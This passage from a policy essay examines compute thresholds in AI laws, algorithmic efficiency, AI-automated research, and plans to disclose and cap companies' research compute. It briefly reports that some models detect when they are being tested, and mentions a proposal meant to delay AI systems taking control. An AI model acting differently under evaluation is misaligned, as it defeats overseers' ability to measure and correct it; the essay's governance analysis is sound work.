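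Hooker's examples weaken this defence less than they do the idea that compute measures risk. Falcon 180B was not dangerous, and a small model overtaking a mediocre large one does not mean the filter has failed. Heim and Koessler's argument depends on new dangerous capabilities appearing first in the largest training runs, where the filter will catch them. The Claude models of 2026 are a more serious problem for that argument, because some were at the frontier but still fell below the threshold.

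This argument also affects where the threshold should be set. Missing a risky model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because the missed model gets no closer look, while the developer of the flagged one loses some time and money. The threshold should therefore be low, and crossing it should at first trigger only light duties, perhaps just a notification and a standard set of tests. The EU comes closest to this, with a lower threshold and a chance for providers to rebut the presumption, although its duties are fairly heavy for those who cannot. The American laws have a high threshold and no second step for models below it.

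The case for such a filter is strong while regulators depend on developers for information. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If the most efficient models fall outside the law, the state will collect evidence mostly about less efficient ones.

### Moving the line

A legislature could lower the threshold automatically each year. If it assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples annually, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. Developers would know the future thresholds when they planned their training runs.

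The rate is hard to choose. If the legislature assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate were tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If it assumed tenfold and the true rate were threefold, the threshold would drop to 10^23 FLOP over the same period while the capability still required 3.7 × 10^24. A run of 10^23 costs about $170,000 on rented H100s, so the law would then cover university groups with quite ordinary models. Revising the threshold each year from measured catch-up on a few dangerous capabilities would avoid the need to guess the rate. California's yearly review could do this, but the Legislature would still have to act on the results, and at tenfold progress a delay of one session would leave the threshold ten times too high.

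A threshold set relative to the frontier could keep the number of covered models steady. Hooker suggests dynamic thresholds that move with the models released each year. Kumar and Manning forecast that if a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, it would catch 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028, a number that a small agency could plausibly examine.

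A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run depends on somebody knowing the size of that run, and one wasteful developer could raise it for everyone. If the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of the Claude models of 2026 would again fall below it. It also doesn't address the spread of older capabilities, since the threshold rises while those capabilities take less compute to reach. A regulator could use it to watch for new dangers but would need another rule for existing ones.

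### Testing models or regulating companies

The Center for Data Innovation would prefer that Congress have a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. Better algorithms could not weaken such a definition, because a model that can help design a pathogen has that ability whether its training took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP.

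The main drawback of testing is that a developer can only test a model that already exists, and by then staff may be using it internally and somebody may have stolen it. Loss is available somewhat earlier, after pretraining, but Kaplan and others have shown how much it leaves out. Tests can also miss abilities that a better prompt or more inference compute would reveal, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A regulator would still need a filter to decide which of many thousands of models to test.

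SB 53 calls for qualities that capability tests don't easily provide. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the factors that the department must weigh when it recommends new definitions. They include alignment with federal law and international standards, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on advance notice and simplicity. It does less well on outside verification, as the poor estimates for Claude show, but a regulator with access to cloud records could estimate it much more accurately than outsiders can.

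A law could instead apply to the developer. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with a trigger such as $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development. A company that finds a way to halve the compute for its next model will probably spend the savings on more research or a stronger model, and so stay covered. A company-wide rule can also cover unreleased models, and it avoids the argument about how to divide the compute used to generate synthetic data among the models trained on it.

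Spending is a better trigger than revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product. Under SB 53's revenue test, a company like that would have avoided the law's heaviest duties even if it had trained the largest model in the world. A proposed ballot initiative, the California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act, is meant to avoid such gaps by using several signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and more than 500 employees in AI. Another factor would be whether the company has models with frontier capabilities, and a commission could adjust the compute figure.

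*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request, considered general developer-level thresholds mostly undesirable. One reason for caution about such thresholds is that a small company may do far more risky work than a large one. Of the measures based on cost, the report found compute the most attractive, provided that legislators combined it with other measures.

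For the leading companies, a spending trigger still looks like the most durable of these fixes, because it does not depend on guessing how fast algorithms will improve. Anthropic would remain covered whether its next model took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. But a spending trigger would not cover a small group that reproduced last year's best model for a few million dollars. To restrain that group, a government would need a low compute threshold and a way to find the group's chips.

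## Whether controlling compute also controls algorithmic research

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works until they have tested it, which requires chips. A government that restricts chips may therefore slow algorithmic research as well as the final training runs. This is probably the best reply to the worry that better algorithms will undo compute governance. On this view, algorithmic gains do substitute for compute, as in the fourth premise, but researchers with fewer chips would find fewer of them.

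*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an extreme version of this reply, in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. The paper calls this assumption contestable. Compute and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete have both grown at steady rates, so in the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. If the model were right, a government that controlled chips would hardly need to worry about algorithms. But the paper also assumes that there will be no software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

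### The compute behind 36 inventions

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pretraining innovations that developers had used, drawn from the technical reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced it. The last column below converts some of these totals into time on a single H100 running at a third of its maximum speed.

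| Innovation | Purpose | Compute in the original paper | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splitting text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 8 hours |
| AdamW | Adjusting parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | 15 hours |
| Transformer | Standard model design | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 34 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeping a model's internal numbers in a steady range | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 5 days |
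| FlashAttention | Moving less data around the chip | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 22 days |

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of FLOP. Some innovations perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking the result doesn't require training a whole model. Such innovations can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. Work on ZeRO, a way of dividing the memory needed for training among many chips, used a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s.

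Barnett then found that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. Limiting them to eight H100s would also have ruled out about half. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

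However, half the innovations may account for more or less than half the progress. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The experiments in the transformer paper would have fitted under either cap, but training Chinchilla alone took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2. A strict cap would have allowed the discovery of the transformer and probably delayed that of the Chinchilla rule for a long time.

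The totals also leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and most of the later tests at larger scale. They cover only published research, and the leading companies may need bigger experiments for the methods they keep secret. A cap could therefore have prevented more than Barnett's count suggests. But researchers under a cap would have found ways to use less compute, and Barnett's totals measure what they used rather than the minimum they needed.

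Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would use 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow research. But the trend may overstate how much compute researchers need, because people with large clusters tend to run large experiments whether or not they have to. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller tests and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They might also turn to methods that suit models trained with little compute. That would be bad for a government, because those methods weaken compute rules the most.

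### Chips in place of researchers

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips per researcher, and researchers then become twice as expensive relative to chips. If σ is 0, the laboratory keeps the same ratio because neither input can replace the other. If σ is 1, it moves to 200 chips per researcher, and if σ is 2.58, to about 600.

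The same number determines how much a shortage of chips would hurt. A common formula for research effort, with compute K and labour L weighted equally, is:

effort = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table starts from a laboratory where K and L both equal 1, so its effort is also 1.

| σ | Ten times the researchers, same compute | A thousand times the researchers, same compute | Same researchers, a tenth of the compute |
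|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 0.43 |

When σ is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of chips to test their ideas on, and effort in this example cannot exceed 2. When σ is above 1, a large enough research staff can make up for almost any shortage of chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and fitted the equation:

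ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily. They then tried a second version, which assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so the compute they require grows with those models. That version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

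The two versions use different prices for compute over the same period. One uses the price of a FLOP, which fell sharply relative to a researcher's salary. The companies used far more compute per employee as it fell, which looks like substitution of compute for researchers. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. The companies kept paying for these experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't work without them.

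The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is a particular problem for the second version, because a fixed ratio makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version isn't very stable either. When they calculated compute prices another way, its σ fell to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but that description seems too favorable for this one.

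Their result is still useful because it shows that the disagreement is about whether small experiments reliably predict what will happen in large models. If they do, clever researchers can do without most of the compute. They can't if the important gains appear only at scale, as the transformer's largest gains apparently did. Reflection AI's practice is somewhere in between. Its largest test models for Beam would have needed roughly a thousandth of the compute of the final pretraining run, if it trained them at the Chinchilla ratio, but it learned little from very small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed reduction like this makes no difference, because the test models still have to grow with the final ones. A steady improvement in predicting from ever smaller tests would make a difference.

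*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model between these extremes, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a tenth of the research compute, progress would run at about 35% of its former speed (0.1^0.45), and a company would need 6.6 times as much labour to make up the difference. METR had attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. The exponents are another researcher's modelling choice, although Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on them. If that result holds, it favours rules that restrict research compute.

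### When the researchers run on chips

Whitfill and Wu's data counts only human research labour, on the assumption that AI contributed nothing before 2025. AI agents now do a growing share of the work, so some research labour runs on compute. Suppose a company sets aside enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a model that can do a researcher's job. If someone finds a way to halve the compute each copy needs, the same chips will run 20,000 copies.

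Research done by AI systems is easier to govern than research done by people in one respect, because an AI system needs chips and electricity even to come up with an idea. The company that runs the system can record what it does, and whoever controls the chips can stop it. Outsiders would still have trouble telling which of its experiments had succeeded.

Replacing human researchers with AI systems also makes a shortage of chips harder to escape. A company that loses nine-tenths of its chips but keeps its human staff can partly substitute their work for compute, to an extent that depends on σ. A company whose researchers are all AI systems loses nine-tenths of its researchers along with nine-tenths of its experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, its research effort then falls to a tenth whatever the value of σ. Progress would probably fall by less than that, because researchers who work in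 parallel partly duplicate each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also models.

Barnett's conclusion about export controls may therefore not hold for much longer. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He argues that this increasingly becomes a research advantage as AI improves, because the country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Chinese developers had enough hardware for most of the experiments in Barnett's catalogue, but they may not have enough to run a staff of AI researchers.

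Governments will find it hard to control research by controlling compute because each chip also supports more research every year. One reason is that each copy of an AI system takes less compute to run. Another is that AI systems are learning to get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how quickly they are improving at this.

TasteVal consists of eight unpublished tasks in AI research, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The AI system being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, but a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt gets 40 hours of compute on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human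 attempt at each task as the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

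Forty hours on an H100 comes to about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly more than the transformer paper used. So on problems of that size, an AI system can now match a good human researcher's progress using less than half as much experimental compute. More reasoning also seems to replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, reason for much longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

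The three-month figure may not apply to the research that governments care about most, for several reasons. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The tasks also come with a fast and accurate score, which real research problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Finally, no TasteVal task needs more than one chip, so the results can't show whether AI systems are equally good at planning experiments of 10^24 FLOP.

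Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a major component that was missing from the existing literature. Neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. This is limited evidence that AI systems can't invent such components, because the human experts' submissions didn't contain any either, and forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone. Still, if algorithmic progress depends on occasional inventions as important as the transformer, nobody has yet shown that AI systems can produce them.

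Economic theory doesn't settle how far automated research can go. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists five possible limits: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI labour replaces human labour, but leaves to future work whether limited experimental compute would stop the process.

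### Disclosing and capping research compute

If research depends heavily on compute, a government could limit that compute directly. The most developed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and makes policy proposals. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* why the group would rather limit research than only delay large training runs. During a delay, researchers would keep finding better methods that went unused, and the next approved run could produce a sudden jump in capability. Other countries might also steal the unused methods.

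Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how companies would disclose what they do with their chips:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the time it took and who started it. For research jobs the log also points to the code and data, and for AI agents, to the research jobs that they launched.
2. The company converts all this into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs into categories. The main ones are serving customers, checking for misuse, research that improves capabilities, and other research. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle.
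3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error and short descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

According to Lifland, the auditor must establish that the compute it can see went where the company says it went, and that there is no other compute. Lifland thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs this kind of check, even one that only delays a company's use of new models in its own research. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them somewhere with real legal liability, such as financial reports.

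The second part of the plan caps the share of compute a company can use to improve capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, that share would fall from 66% to 20%, and the share used to serve customers would rise from 19% to 51%. Moving chips from research to customers has some commercial appeal, and Leicht (2026) notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might do it. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

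A cap on the share of its compute that a company can use for research doesn't fix the amount. Lowering the share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute doubled every nine months, the 15% would be as large as the original 66% after about 19 months. If its AI researchers became twice as efficient with experiments every three months, as on TasteVal, that alone would offset the cut in a little over six months. The company would still be well behind where it would have been without the cap, but a regulator that wanted to hold research to a steady pace would have to keep lowering the percentage, just as it would have to keep lowering a compute threshold.

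Other versions of the idea differ mainly in when the limit applies and how strict it is. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to move compute and staff from the risky activities to new applications or safety work, but only if automated research passes a danger threshold. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a fixed cap on total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs in case companies evade the first two.

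### Capabilities research and everything else

All of these plans need to distinguish research that improves capabilities from research that doesn't. Dean and Larsen would count any compute used to make models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experiments on algorithms, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with any of this. They concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

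In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the term so that reasonable experts would mostly agree on which projects count. The simplest definition would include everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use the rest of their compute for safety research, and because they want people outside the companies to have access to the models. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, since it is worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include work that doesn't.

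That is sensible for a cap, but companies would contest many decisions about what counts as safety research, because billions of dollars of compute would be at stake. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, was useful for both safety and capabilities. A company's safety team would have called it safety research, an auditor who followed Westover and Sheffield would probably have called it capabilities research, and both would have had a reasonable case. Leicht thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also finds them fairly easy to game.

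In August, Lifland and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by proposing minimum shares of compute instead of a cap. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for anything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. Auditors would then not have to judge whether the research was really about safety, because few companies would want to develop a valuable training method and then give it to their competitors. But if the published work did produce an efficiency gain, every other developer would have it at once.

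Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This part of their definition fits Barnett's findings worst, since a quarter of the innovations in the catalogue took almost no FLOP. Even a strict cap would allow many small experiments. A company with a million H100s, limited to 15% of them, could still perform about 5 × 10^19 FLOP every second, which is more than all the experiments in the transformer paper used. The cap would reduce the number of large experiments and of AI researchers, and so presumably the number of ideas that get a proper test. It could not stop people from trying ideas that need little compute, and it would not restrict a group outside the system that had a few chips and some talented people.

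Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any given detail and that they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent. They argue that the basic form of their audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to mislead the auditor. They think further measures could hold the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the cap allows. An error of that size would weaken the cap, but the cap would still be useful.

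A government could also restrict which AI systems do the research. Under a deployment lag, a company could use only models older than a set age, perhaps nine months, for its own AI research. Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) rate a compute cap as about equal to a lag or slightly better in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. The cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while the benefits of a lag are more structural and take longer to appear. They would ideally use both, but they think the two are close enough that if one is clearly more feasible, governments should choose it.
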